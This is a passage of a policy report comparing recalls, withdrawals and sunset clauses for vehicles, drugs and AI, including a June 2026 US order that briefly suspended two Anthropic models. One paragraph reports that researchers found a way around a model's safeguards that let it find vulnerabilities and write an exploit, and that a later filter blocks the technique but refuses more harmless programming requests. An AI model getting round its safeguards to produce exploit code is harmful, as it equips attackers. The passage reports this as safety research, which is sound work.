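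GAO's *Federal Highway Administration* (1999), a report from the audit office of Congress, sets out the agency's estimates of costs and benefits. Operators would have to refit 815,000 trailers. Tape and labour would cost $126 to $174 per trailer, depending on length, and lost earnings would add $140. The total came to $228 million, or about $280 a trailer. Cars hitting the sides or backs of trailers at night killed 447 people a year, and the agency expected tape to prevent 15% of these crashes. It estimated the savings at $360 million over ten years, or about $440 a trailer.

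The trucking industry disputed both figures. TTNews' *Reflective Tape Retrofit Goes Ahead* reports that industry officials put the cost closer to $1 billion, which would be nearly three times the benefit. The main trucking association pointed out that fatal night-time collisions had risen from 292 in 1994 to 315 in 1995, although all new trailers had tape by then. It conceded that the numbers were too small to prove anything, and new trailers were still a small part of the fleet. The 15% estimate had better support, from an early 1980s study that compared trailers with and without tape. But the study covered only box-shaped trailers, and the trucking company Yellow argued that flatbeds have different visibility problems.

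Tape was practical to require on trailers already in use because workers could stick it on without altering them. The agency let operators use colours other than red and white until June 2009, so companies that had already fitted their own tape did not have to replace it immediately. In 2025 the agency now responsible for truck safety proposed repealing the requirement because almost all the trailers it covered had gone out of use (FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2025)). The requirement was still in the federal code in July 2026.

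### A recall by software update

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States, to update their software remotely. NHTSA had spent more than two years investigating crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, and was concerned that the system's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but agreed to the recall. Almost immediately, it began sending out the update, which added more prominent warnings and further checks on drivers.

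NHTSA had relied on the law on defects because no federal standard specified how a driver assistance system must monitor the driver. In April 2024, after finding crashes in cars that had received the remote update, it opened another investigation to determine whether the update was adequate. Drivers could also reverse part of the remedy themselves. Remote updates avoid the usual problem of owners ignoring recall letters, but regulators still have to check that the updates work.

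### New duties on approved medicines

Until 2007, the FDA had to negotiate with companies over new warnings on approved drugs. In 2000, a trial linked the painkiller Vioxx to heart attacks, but the FDA and Merck, the drug's maker, did not agree on new wording for the label until April 2002. The FDA could have threatened to withdraw the drug's approval, but that was a drastic response to a dispute over a label. Merck took Vioxx off the market in September 2004 after another trial confirmed the risk.

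Congress responded in 2007 by giving FDA the power to order label changes for serious risks, with a timetable:

1. FDA notifies the company of new safety information that it believes the label should include.
2. The company has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why the label should stay as it is.
3. If FDA disagrees with the reply, the two sides have up to 30 days for discussions, unless FDA extends them.
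4. FDA then has 15 days to order a change.
5. The company has 15 days to submit the new label, or five days to appeal.

Without an extension or an appeal, these steps take at most 90 days, and FDA can shorten them if public health requires it. A company that disobeys faces fines and can no longer lawfully sell the drug.

FDA can also require companies to study a serious risk after approval. It must first find that reports of side effects and its own monitoring data would not be enough. It can require a clinical trial only if a less demanding study would not answer the question.

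FDA used both powers on long-acting beta agonists, a group of asthma drugs that relax the airways but had been linked to deaths from asthma. In February 2010 it told manufacturers to change the labels, and the new ones were ready by June. In April 2011 it ordered five trials, with about 53,000 patients in total, to find out whether adding one of these drugs to an inhaled steroid was more dangerous than using the steroid alone. Four were completed, and they showed no significant increase in serious asthma problems. In December 2017, more than six years after ordering the trials, FDA removed its most prominent warning from inhalers that combine the two drugs, because the results had shown it was unnecessary for them. Patients had used the inhalers throughout.

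If a warning isn't enough, FDA can withdraw its approval. The company can ask for a hearing first, and disputes can last for decades, as with the oestrogen pills. In an emergency, the health secretary can suspend an approval before the hearing. The secretary did this in 1977 with phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. Even then, doctors had 90 days to move patients to other treatments.

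### Corrective action under the AI Act

Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems begin, a provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform its customers. Withdrawal means stopping further supply. Recall means getting the system back, taking it out of service or disabling it for those who already have it.

National authorities can also order these measures, with a deadline of at most fifteen working days. If the provider does not act, they can ban or restrict the system in their country. They can also demand changes to a system that complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission has similar powers over general-purpose models and can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

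The power to act against compliant but dangerous systems resembles the American law on vehicle defects, because authorities don't have to show that the provider broke a specific requirement. It is unclear whether this power covers exempt hiring tools. Read literally, Article 111 also exempts them from the rules on corrective action, so an authority would have to rely on other laws. The owner of an old car doesn't benefit from newer standards but can still have a dangerous defect repaired. Legislators could easily have given people affected by exempt AI systems the same protection by stating that the powers to deal with dangerous systems apply whatever a system's age.

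### Hosted, downloaded and built-in systems

If the vendor of a hosted hiring tool learns that the tool marks down applicants with career breaks, it can correct the tool for every customer at once, far more cheaply than a car maker can recall cars to a workshop. But customers may have built their work around the old behaviour. An employer halfway through a recruitment round may find that the tool ranks Monday's applicants differently from Friday's. The employer should accept this if the fault is dangerous. If the change is less urgent, the vendor could keep the old version running for a few weeks so that employers can finish the round and test the new one. This costs the vendor little, but the vendor must stop new customers from choosing the old version.

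Developers lose control of an open-weight model once they publish its weights, as Khawam notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). In August 2024, for example, the AI company Runway removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Other users soon uploaded copies, and existing downloads kept working.

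After people have downloaded a model, authorities can still order its developer and hosting sites to stop offering it, which makes it harder for new users to find. They can also order an employer to stop using a hiring tool that runs on a downloaded copy, or order the vendor to replace the model inside it. But such orders do little to stop people from running the model at home, so most of the protection has to come before release.

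For AI built into a product, regulators have to go through the product's manufacturer. Tesla could correct Autopilot quickly because it makes both the software and the car, and has a permanent connection to its cars. If a hospital scanner uses a model from another company, the scanner's manufacturer has to obtain a corrected version, test it with the scanner and get it to the hospitals. The hospitals may then need to take the scanner out of use while they install the new version. If the model's developer has closed, the manufacturer may have to switch the AI function off and leave doctors to read the images without it.

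### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

The most abrupt withdrawal of AI models so far happened in the United States in June 2026, under an export law. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes what has developed since as a de facto licensing system, run under an unpublished government framework. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an order for a voluntary framework on advanced models, which disclaimed any intention to require licences to release them.

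A week later, Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected partners could use it, to defend computer systems. At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that day.

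#### Legal basis

The Commerce Department cited two powers. A 2018 law allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Export regulations let the department tell a company by letter that it needs a licence for particular exports because of an unacceptable risk that they will serve foreign military intelligence. Such a letter takes effect at once and needs no public consultation, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The department had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

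It was doubtful whether using a hosted model counts as an export, because the model's weights stay on the developer's servers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. The regulation on military intelligence concerns specific countries, such as China and Russia, whereas the letter applied to Canadians too.

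Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the possible defence that access might amount to handing over the technology, because foreign developers can put large numbers of questions to a model and train their own on the answers. The essay finds this unconvincing, since the export regulations don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The government's case was stronger for Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights.

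#### Notice and evidence

The letter gave Anthropic no time to prepare and did not explain the security concern. But officials may have warned the company informally. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that officials had first asked Anthropic to fix a weakness in Fable 5 or withdraw it, and that the company had refused.

Researchers at Amazon had reported the weakness, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. With their technique, the model identified software vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit one of them. Sacks said that this made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic called the technique narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. In its own tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all the models it tested could reproduce the exploit. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the danger justified an immediate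 shutdown.

#### Effect on users

Customers lost access on the day the letter arrived. Legion LegalTech, a Californian legal software company, sued the government on 23 June because its developers included Canadians working from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". That seems exaggerated, since Fable 5 had been out for only three days and Anthropic's older models still worked. A shutdown a year after release would have hurt far more customers. The order also interrupted safety testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, which lost access to the models.

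On 26 June the department let a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, nearly three weeks after users had lost it. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so users got back a slightly more restrictive model.

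The solution resembled a vehicle recall, in which the manufacturer fixes a specific fault and users keep the product. An order to fix the weakness within two weeks could have achieved the same result without a shutdown, if Anthropic was right about the danger. If Sacks was right, the government had good reason to stop public access in the meantime, but a rule based on nationality was a poor way to do it. The letter did not on its face stop American criminals from using the model, and they could misuse it too.

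Even critics of the order accept that a government may sometimes need to stop a model quickly. Anthropic wants such a power to follow a transparent process set by law. Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, proposes that Congress allow temporary restrictions but require the government to disclose them and let companies challenge them in court. Congress might also be able to overturn them. These limits would be useful under any president, though the think tank has often opposed the Trump administration and bases part of its argument on the administration's record of punishing opponents, including an earlier dispute with Anthropic. The limits would also bring AI closer to drug law, under which the health secretary can suspend an approval before a hearing but must give the company a prompt one afterwards.

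### Retiring a model with notice

Developers withdraw far more models for commercial reasons than governments withdraw for safety reasons. An old model takes up computing capacity that a newer one could use. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users complained, some because they had grown attached to the older model's manner, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days.

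OpenAI retired the model more carefully the following year. On 29 January 2026, it gave users fifteen days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but with hundreds of millions of users, that could be several hundred thousand people. The announcement did not affect businesses that used GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface.

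Businesses generally need more time to switch models than people who use a chatbot. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. If the vendor of a hiring tool got 60 days' notice but needed 90 days to test a replacement for errors and bias, it would have to suspend the tool for a month or switch to a model it had not fully tested. The AI Act sets no minimum notice for retiring a model, so a vendor that needs more time has to negotiate it in its contract or build on a model it can run itself.

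## Approvals and rules that expire

Legislators can use a sunset clause to set a date on which an approval, a rule or a regulator's power lapses unless someone renews it. The effect depends on which of these lapses. When an approval lapses, the company has to stop selling the product, so it must make the case for renewal. When a safety rule lapses, companies no longer have to follow it, so its supporters must win a new vote to keep it. When a regulator's power or funding lapses, the rules still stand, but the regulator may be unable to apply them.

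### Renewing drug approvals in the EU

The EU approves most new medicines for five years at first. The company must apply for renewal at least nine months before that period ends, and regulators reassess the medicine's benefits and risks using what they have learned since it went on sale. After one renewal the approval normally has no end date, as Abreu Advogados' *New rules on the validity of marketing authorisations for medicinal products* explains. Regulators can demand one more renewal after another five years on safety grounds, for instance if too few patients have taken the medicine to reveal rare side effects.

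Regulators have to decide at the first renewal whether to require a second. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the whole EU, told companies in its *Overview of comments received on draft guideline* that it could not return a medicine with unlimited approval to the renewal cycle. One drug company, LFB, had asked why regulators should fix a second review five years ahead instead of monitoring a doubtful medicine until they had settled the problem. EMA replied that the law prescribed five years. LFB had a point, since a side effect that emerges in year six should not wait until year ten. However, regulators can suspend or restrict a medicine at any time.

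Under a reform that EU legislators agreed in December 2025, approvals will have no end date from the start, unless EMA's scientific committees want a renewal for safety reasons. EMA says this will avoid "unnecessary administrative burden". The new rules are due to apply from 2028, according to EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*. The change probably reduces safety only slightly, because companies must still report side effects. But a medicine that produces no alarming reports may never get a second full assessment.

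An EU medicine approval also lapses if the company does not sell the medicine within three years of getting the approval, or stops selling it for three years in a row (EMA's *Sunset clause*). A company that stops selling a medicine in March 2027 and has not resumed by March 2030 normally needs a new approval, under the requirements in force at that time. This removes unused approvals without taking anything away from patients. A similar clause in the AI Act could end the exemption for an old hiring tool that its vendor had stopped selling, so the vendor could not bring it back years later under the old rules.

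Some medicines for serious diseases reach European patients before the evidence is complete. Their "conditional" approval lasts one year, according to the European Medicines Agency. The company has to renew it each year until it finishes the remaining studies, and can then get an ordinary approval.

### Early approvals in the United States

FDA has also approved drugs on early evidence since 1992, but these approvals have no end date. Under "accelerated approval", it accepts a measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, such as a shrinking tumour. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. If the trial is late, the approval stays valid until FDA withdraws it.

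In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, researchers followed 90 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020:

| Outcome | Uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit confirmed | 51 | 57% |
| Still waiting for confirmation | 23 | 26% |
| Withdrawn | 16 | 18% |

Patients were shown to live longer in only 27 of the 90 cases. In 30 there was no evidence that they did, and in 33 it was unknown whether they did. More uses had confirmed benefits than evidence of longer survival, partly because confirmatory trials often rely on indirect measures too. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, a study of 38 drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2017, found that the confirmatory trials for 23 of them used only indirect measures. A trial can therefore confirm the benefit of a drug that shrinks tumours by showing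 only that the tumours take longer to grow back.

An automatic end date would have put more pressure on companies to finish their trials, but it is hard to choose one date for all drugs. FDA gave the companies in the second study a median of 49 months to finish their trials, and a quarter of the drugs had 64 months or more. If every accelerated approval had lapsed after five years, those drugs would have left the market before their trials were due.

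Some evidence suggests that the drugs whose follow-up trials finish latest are also the weakest. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 uses of cancer drugs that FDA had moved from accelerated to regular approval by August 2024. Uses with a low benefit or safety concerns at the start took longer to receive regular approval, while those with a high benefit in the later trial received it sooner. An end date would therefore tend to remove the less useful drugs first. But the study covered only drugs that eventually received regular approval, and a trial can also be slow because the disease is rare.

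#### Makena

Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, shows how long an early approval can stay in force after the evidence no longer supports it. The FDA granted accelerated approval in February 2011 for women who had already had one premature baby. The company then had trouble recruiting American women for the confirmatory trial, because they could get the drug from their own doctors without risking a placebo. Most of the roughly 1,700 participants came from Russia and Ukraine.

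In March 2019 the company announced that the trial had failed. The drug had not reduced premature births or made babies healthier. FDA proposed to withdraw its approval in October 2020, but the company asked for a hearing, which took place two years later. FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal, and the agency withdrew the approval in April 2023, twelve years after granting it. Makena stayed on sale during the dispute, as the old drugs in the 1962 review had done.

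In the United States, the company could keep selling the drug during the long argument over the failed trial. Under the EU's one-year approvals, it would have needed a renewal soon after the trial failed, so a long argument would have hurt it. But with annual renewals, regulators could withdraw a useful drug only because its trial is slow. They can avoid this by renewing the approval while the trial makes progress, though renewals may then become routine.

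#### The 2022 reform

In December 2022 Congress strengthened FDA's control over these trials without adding an end date. FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. This helps with recruitment because patients can't yet get the drug outside the trial. Companies must report on the trial's progress about every six months. FDA no longer has to hold a formal hearing before withdrawing an approval, but the company can meet the head of the agency or a deputy and appeal in writing, and the public can comment.

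FDA first used the shorter procedure for Pepaxto, a drug for a blood cancer. It proposed withdrawal in July 2023 and completed it in February 2024, taking seven months compared with thirty for Makena. The comparison slightly overstates the reform's effect, because Pepaxto's maker had already stopped selling the drug in the United States and so had less to lose from withdrawal.

### Certificates for vehicles and AI systems

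EU approvals for vehicle types have no fixed end date. The European Commission proposed a five-year limit in 2016, after Volkswagen had cheated in emission tests, but legislators chose a check instead. If nobody has updated the approval file of a car or van for seven years, the authority must verify that the model still complies with all the rules that apply to it. For lorries and buses the period is ten years. An approval usually ends only when a new rule for all new vehicles takes effect and the approval does not cover it. (The certificate for a manufacturer's update procedures, which lasts three years, is an exception.)

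Under the AI Act, certificates from independent assessors last up to five years for AI in regulated products and up to four for stand-alone systems, and the provider can extend them after a new assessment. But providers assess most stand-alone systems themselves, without a certificate. A hiring-tool vendor that completes its assessment in December 2027 never has to repeat it unless it substantially modifies the tool, even if researchers later discover better tests for bias. The vendor must monitor the tool in use and correct any breach it finds, but the Act sets no date for anyone outside the company to review the tool.

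### Renewing the FDA's funding

Congress first let FDA charge drug companies fees in 1992, when applications were piling up and companies could not predict how long a decision would take, according to American Action Forum's *Primer*. The power lasts five years at a time and next expires on 30 September 2027, along with similar fee programmes for medical devices, generic drugs and biosimilars (close copies of biological medicines). If Congress did not renew the power, companies would still need FDA's approval to sell a new drug, but FDA would lose the fees that pay for much of its review work. Slower reviews would delay new drugs for patients and revenue for companies.

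Nobody wants that outcome, so Congress has to pass the renewal bill. Mondaq's *FDA User Fee Act Reauthorization* explains that Congress therefore uses the bill to pass other reforms too. The 2007 renewal of this funding power helped to produce a lasting safety rule, because it was part of the law that let FDA order new warnings on drug labels, which FDA could not do during the dispute over Vioxx.

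In 2022 the deadline delayed a reform of accelerated approval. The House of Representatives had attached the reform to the fee renewal, but the two chambers could not agree on the whole package in time. Congress renewed the fees without the reform on 30 September, the last day before the power expired. It passed the reform three months later in a general spending law.

Companies have a strong position in these renewals because they pay the fees and negotiate the terms with FDA before Congress votes. Industry and FDA negotiators met 127 times over the agreement for 2028 to 2032, according to Orelli (2026) in *BIO 2026*. Other groups had far less access. In April 2026, FDA presented the proposed agreement to consumer groups at a two-hour meeting, the sixth in a series of public consultations (FDA, 2026). The groups raised concerns about public health outcomes, transparency and researchers'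 access to data.

The negotiations also covered where companies first test new drugs on people, which the government wanted to happen in the United States. BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) reports that the industry appeared to have replaced a proposed $10 million penalty for testing first abroad with a $2 million fee reduction for testing first in the United States.

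FDA published the proposed agreement on 14 August 2026 and took comments until 16 October, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). FDA must send the final version to Congress by 15 January 2027, which leaves legislators less than nine months to act. In *As PDUFA VIII talks begin, FDA wants 'America First' on the table* (2025), BioCentury expected the White House or Congress to be tempted to use the bill as a bargaining chip.

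### Regulations that expire unless officials review them

On 19 January 2021, the last full day of President Trump's first term, the US health department issued a rule under which most of its regulations would expire unless officials reviewed them. A regulation would lapse on the latest of three dates, all counted to the end of a calendar year:

- five years after the new rule took effect
- ten years after the department issued the regulation
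- ten years after the department last assessed it and, where necessary, reviewed it

Officials first had to assess whether a regulation had a significant economic effect on a substantial number of small businesses and other small organisations. If it did, they had to review it in full. They then normally had two years to make any changes they found necessary. The health secretary could postpone a regulation's expiry once, by up to a year. A 1980 law already required agencies to review regulations with such an effect, and the threat of expiry was meant to make sure they did.

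The department under President Biden withdrew the rule before it took effect. In the Department of Health and Human Services' *Withdrawing Rule on Securing Updated and Necessary Statutory Evaluations Timely* (2022), it kept the original estimate of 18,000 regulations, most of which officials could assess in groups of about five, but greatly increased the estimated time per task:

| Task | Number in the first five years | Original estimate, hours each | Revised estimate, hours each |
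|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | 3,415 | 3 to 10 | 40 to 100 |
| Full review | 506 | 40 to 100 for most, 250 to 500 for the oldest | 500 to 1,000 |

At the revised rates, the work would have taken 77,920 to 169,500 hours a year. With 1,160 working hours available per employee, the department would have needed 67 to 146 full-time staff in each of the first five years. People outside the department would have spent even longer writing comments.

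The new administration opposed the rule, so it had a reason to estimate high, but the original figures were hardly credible. Officials would have had to invite and read comments, collect data, consult experts and publish their analysis in three to ten hours. The department had around 80,000 employees and could have found 146 people, but it would have had to take economists, lawyers and scientists away from other work.

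The greater danger was a missed deadline. If officials had completed 99% of the assessments on time, about 180 regulations would still have lapsed without anyone deciding that they should. Some of these might have set safety requirements for food or determined who could get medical care. The rule was written on the assumption that no regulation would expire by accident.

Amendments made the dates harder to track. For example, a 2015 food safety rule also revised sections that dated from eight different years between 1975 and 2008. Under the expiry rule, each of those sections could have had its own end date, and officials might have had to review the same section several times.

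Santa Clara County in California and other plaintiffs sued in March 2021, and the department postponed the rule twice before withdrawing it in May 2022. The department concluded that an agency could not lawfully schedule thousands of regulations to expire without considering what each one did. It did not object to putting an end date in a single regulation after asking the public about that date.

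#### The 2025 order on energy rules

In April 2025, President Trump returned to the idea with an order, *Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting to Unleash American Energy*, that tells energy and environmental agencies to put end dates into many of their regulations. Existing regulations are to expire a year after the agency's sunset rule takes effect, and new ones within five years. Agencies can extend a date as often as they like, but never to more than five years ahead, and amending a regulation does not extend its end date. The order applies only as far as other laws allow.

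The agencies have applied the executive order cautiously. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Implementation of the Executive Order Entitled Zero-Based Budgeting to Unleash American Energy* (2025) put end dates on 53 regulations that the commission considered outdated, duplicative or seldom used. One was a transitional provision that had served no purpose since July 2005. Seventeen others dealt with petitions under parts of a law that Congress had since repealed. The commission left out regulations that it needed to carry out its legal duties, and it dropped one provision after an objection. The rest were due to lapse on 5 December 2026 unless the commission extended them.

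The Department of Energy tried to set expiry dates for 21 parts of its regulations, including its rules on nuclear accidents and on protecting contractors' employees. It expected no controversy, but critics objected that the regulations would lapse even if the department never held the public consultations it had promised, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). The department withdrew the rule on 9 July 2026, four days before it would have taken effect, but an identical proposal was still pending.

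The commission's list suggests that end dates work well for removing regulations that nobody uses. Agencies could also repeal these regulations, so the main benefit of an end date is that someone has to go through the files. If a regulation still protects people, an end date creates a risk that agencies would avoid by repealing regulations only after a proper review.

### Experience with sunset laws

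Supporters of sunset clauses argue that legislators rarely return to an old law unless something forces them to. An end date sets a deadline for deciding whether to keep the law, by which time there should be evidence of how it has worked. It can also make a law easier to pass, because opponents know they will get another chance to oppose it.

In the best-known system, Texas state agencies cease to exist after a set period, usually twelve years, unless the legislature renews them. A permanent commission reviews each agency beforehand and recommends changes. According to Jones Day's *Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Longstanding Texas Act* (2025), the 2025 energy order creates no equivalent commission. This is a serious omission, because a deadline leads to new evidence only if someone has the time and money to collect it.

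The wider American record is mixed. Thirty-six states adopted sunset laws between 1976 and 1981, but about a third of them had repealed or suspended the laws by 1990, according to a survey by the political scientist Richard Kearney. Legislators spent a lot of time on reviews and renewed most agencies. Some agencies may have improved to survive, so the high renewal rate doesn't prove that the reviews were useless. But Kearney counted agencies and reviews, so his survey cannot show whether the public was any safer.

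Renewal deadlines also give people leverage to press unrelated demands. In 2017 Texas had to renew the board that licenses its doctors. The lieutenant governor put the board at risk by holding up the routine bill to force a special session on property taxes and on which toilets transgender people could use. The legislature renewed the board that summer.

Protections with expiry dates sometimes lapse. In 1994 Congress banned the sale of many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban ended in September 2004 when Congress did not renew it. A law that shields companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats lapsed for six weeks in late 2025, during a government shutdown. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency, as well as doubts about the law itself,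 held up a long-term renewal.

Frequent renewals add to this risk. If a law has a chance *p* of passing each renewal and needs one every *n* years, its chance of remaining in force beyond year *T* is

*p*^(*T*/*n*)

when *T* is a multiple of *n* and the votes are independent. Suppose each renewal has a 95% chance of success. A law with a five-year term needs six renewals to last beyond its thirtieth year, and has a 74% chance of doing so. With a three-year term, it needs ten renewals and the chance falls to 60%. Shorter terms give legislators fresher evidence, but also more opportunities to fail.

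### Expiry clauses in AI laws

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect on 1 May 2024 and was due to expire on 7 May 2025. It originally required people in licensed professions, such as accountants and nurses, to disclose when clients were dealing with generative AI. Shortly before the Act was due to expire, the legislature postponed the expiry date by about two years and, in a separate law, narrowed the Act, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*.

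The deadline probably helped bring legislators back to the subject after only one year, but that year gave them little evidence. The extension was routine. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025) changed only the date. Under the current text, the Act ends on 1 July 2027. Legislators amended parts of it again in 2026, and the Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) still lists that end date for those parts.

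In June 2026 two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, a federal law that would expire in part. It would impose transparency and auditing duties on developers of the most advanced models. It would also override state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models, such as California's law on frontier models. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that the duties and the override would both end after three years unless Congress renewed them. State laws on the use of AI and general laws would remain in force throughout, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

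Giving both parts the same end date has some merit, because AI companies would want Congress to renew the override and safety advocates would want it to renew the duties. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but considers the override so sweeping that the draft would do more harm than good as written.

If the draft became law and then lapsed, state laws that it had overridden would normally apply again, because an override suspends a state law without repealing it. States that had not passed a law before the override would have none to apply and would need time to write one. Developers would have to switch from federal duties to several sets of state duties on a single day. As the expiry date approached, a developer might put off an expensive audit in the hope that the duty would disappear.

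The EU's AI Act has no end date. It relies on reviews by the European Commission, which must consider every year whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need changing. The Commission must also report on how the whole law is working by August 2029 and every four years after that. If it misses the date, or if legislators ignore the report, the law's duties continue.

The AI Act puts a weak time limit on the Commission's power to change certain details by delegated act, without reopening the whole law. The power lasts for five years from August 2024, then renews automatically for another five years unless the European Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end. The American fee power, by contrast, ends unless Congress votes to keep it.

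The table shows what happens in each case if nobody acts, assuming that Congress has passed the draft federal law:

| Provision | Result if nobody acts | Who must act to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Utah's AI Act | Ends on 1 July 2027 | State legislature |
| Draft federal duties on developers | End after three years | Congress |
| Draft federal override of state laws | Ends after three years | Congress |
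| EU duties for high-risk systems | Continue indefinitely | EU legislators |
| Commission's power to change details | Continues for another five years from August 2029 | European Parliament or Council |
| EU certificates for AI systems | Lapse after four or five years at most | Provider and its assessor |

The case for an end date is stronger for AI than for most products, because legislators know less about what the technology will do in five years. A duty written for the models of 2026 may be pointless by 2030, and under the EU's approach companies would still have to comply with it. But the duty may also prove too weak, and then an end date would remove what protection there is when people need more. The EU was able to revise the AI Act without an end date, postponing duties and adding a ban within two years of the Act's entry into force. However, it acted under pressure from an approaching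 application date, and there will be no such deadline once all the duties apply.

Legislators could also put an end date on an exemption. Spain, for example, proposed ending the AI Act's exemption for all old high-risk systems in August 2030. Unless legislators intervened, the Act's duties would then have applied to more systems, and vendors that wanted to keep the exemption would have had to explain why their tools still deserved it.

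## Updating thresholds, standards and company safety frameworks

An end date makes legislators reconsider a whole law, but often only one number or test method in it is out of date. Legislators therefore leave much of the technical detail to others, who can usually change it without a new law. Changing California's threshold, however, does require a new law.

| Technical detail | Who changes it | Who can stop a change |
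|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold in the EU's AI Act | European Commission | European Parliament or Council |
| Compute threshold in California's SB 53 | State legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | Governor, by veto |
| EU harmonised standard | European standards bodies | Commission, by refusing to cite it |
| EU code of practice | Independent experts, with companies and others | Commission, by finding it inadequate |
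| Evidence that a driverless car is safe, under a new UN regulation | Manufacturer | Approval authority |
| Company safety framework | The company | Nobody outside it |

### Two compute thresholds

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which an AI model falls under stricter rules. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to belong to the "systemic risk" class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold.

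A common estimate of the computation used to train a language model is six times the number of parameters times the number of word fragments in the training data. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion word fragments. That gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, above the EU's threshold but below California's.

Legislators based thresholds on training computation because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. For some years it was also a fair guide to how capable a model would be.

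The Commission can raise or lower the EU's threshold by delegated act to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware. After it consults national experts and adopts a change, either the Parliament or the Council can object within three months, or six if either asks for more time. Either can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, but delegated acts already in force remain valid. Legislators did not change the threshold of 10²⁵ when they amended the Act in July 2026.

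The European Commission can also put a model in the stricter class even if it is below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It considers criteria such as test results and the number of business users. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it does not belong in that class.

California's procedure is slower. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year but can only recommend updates, as the National Law Review explains. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. According to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, the recommendations must draw on technological developments, international standards and the views of interested groups. A new threshold passed in an ordinary bill in 2027 would normally apply from January 2028.

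An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency reset the threshold itself from 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing among other things that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

### Capable models below the line

Newsom's objection now looks stronger. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The company later confirmed that the figure includes training after the initial stage, according to a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). SB 53 also counts that training, so the models do fall below its threshold.

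Anthropic therefore did not have to publish a transparency report under SB 53 for any of those models, however capable they were. Another commenter on the forum points out that the largest Claude models may still have exceeded 10²⁶ operations. If any did, Anthropic counts as a frontier developer and must have a safety framework, but the framework only has to cover models above that threshold.

A fixed number loses its meaning because developers learn to get more from the same computation. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a model that needs *T* operations today will need

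*T* / *g*ᵗ

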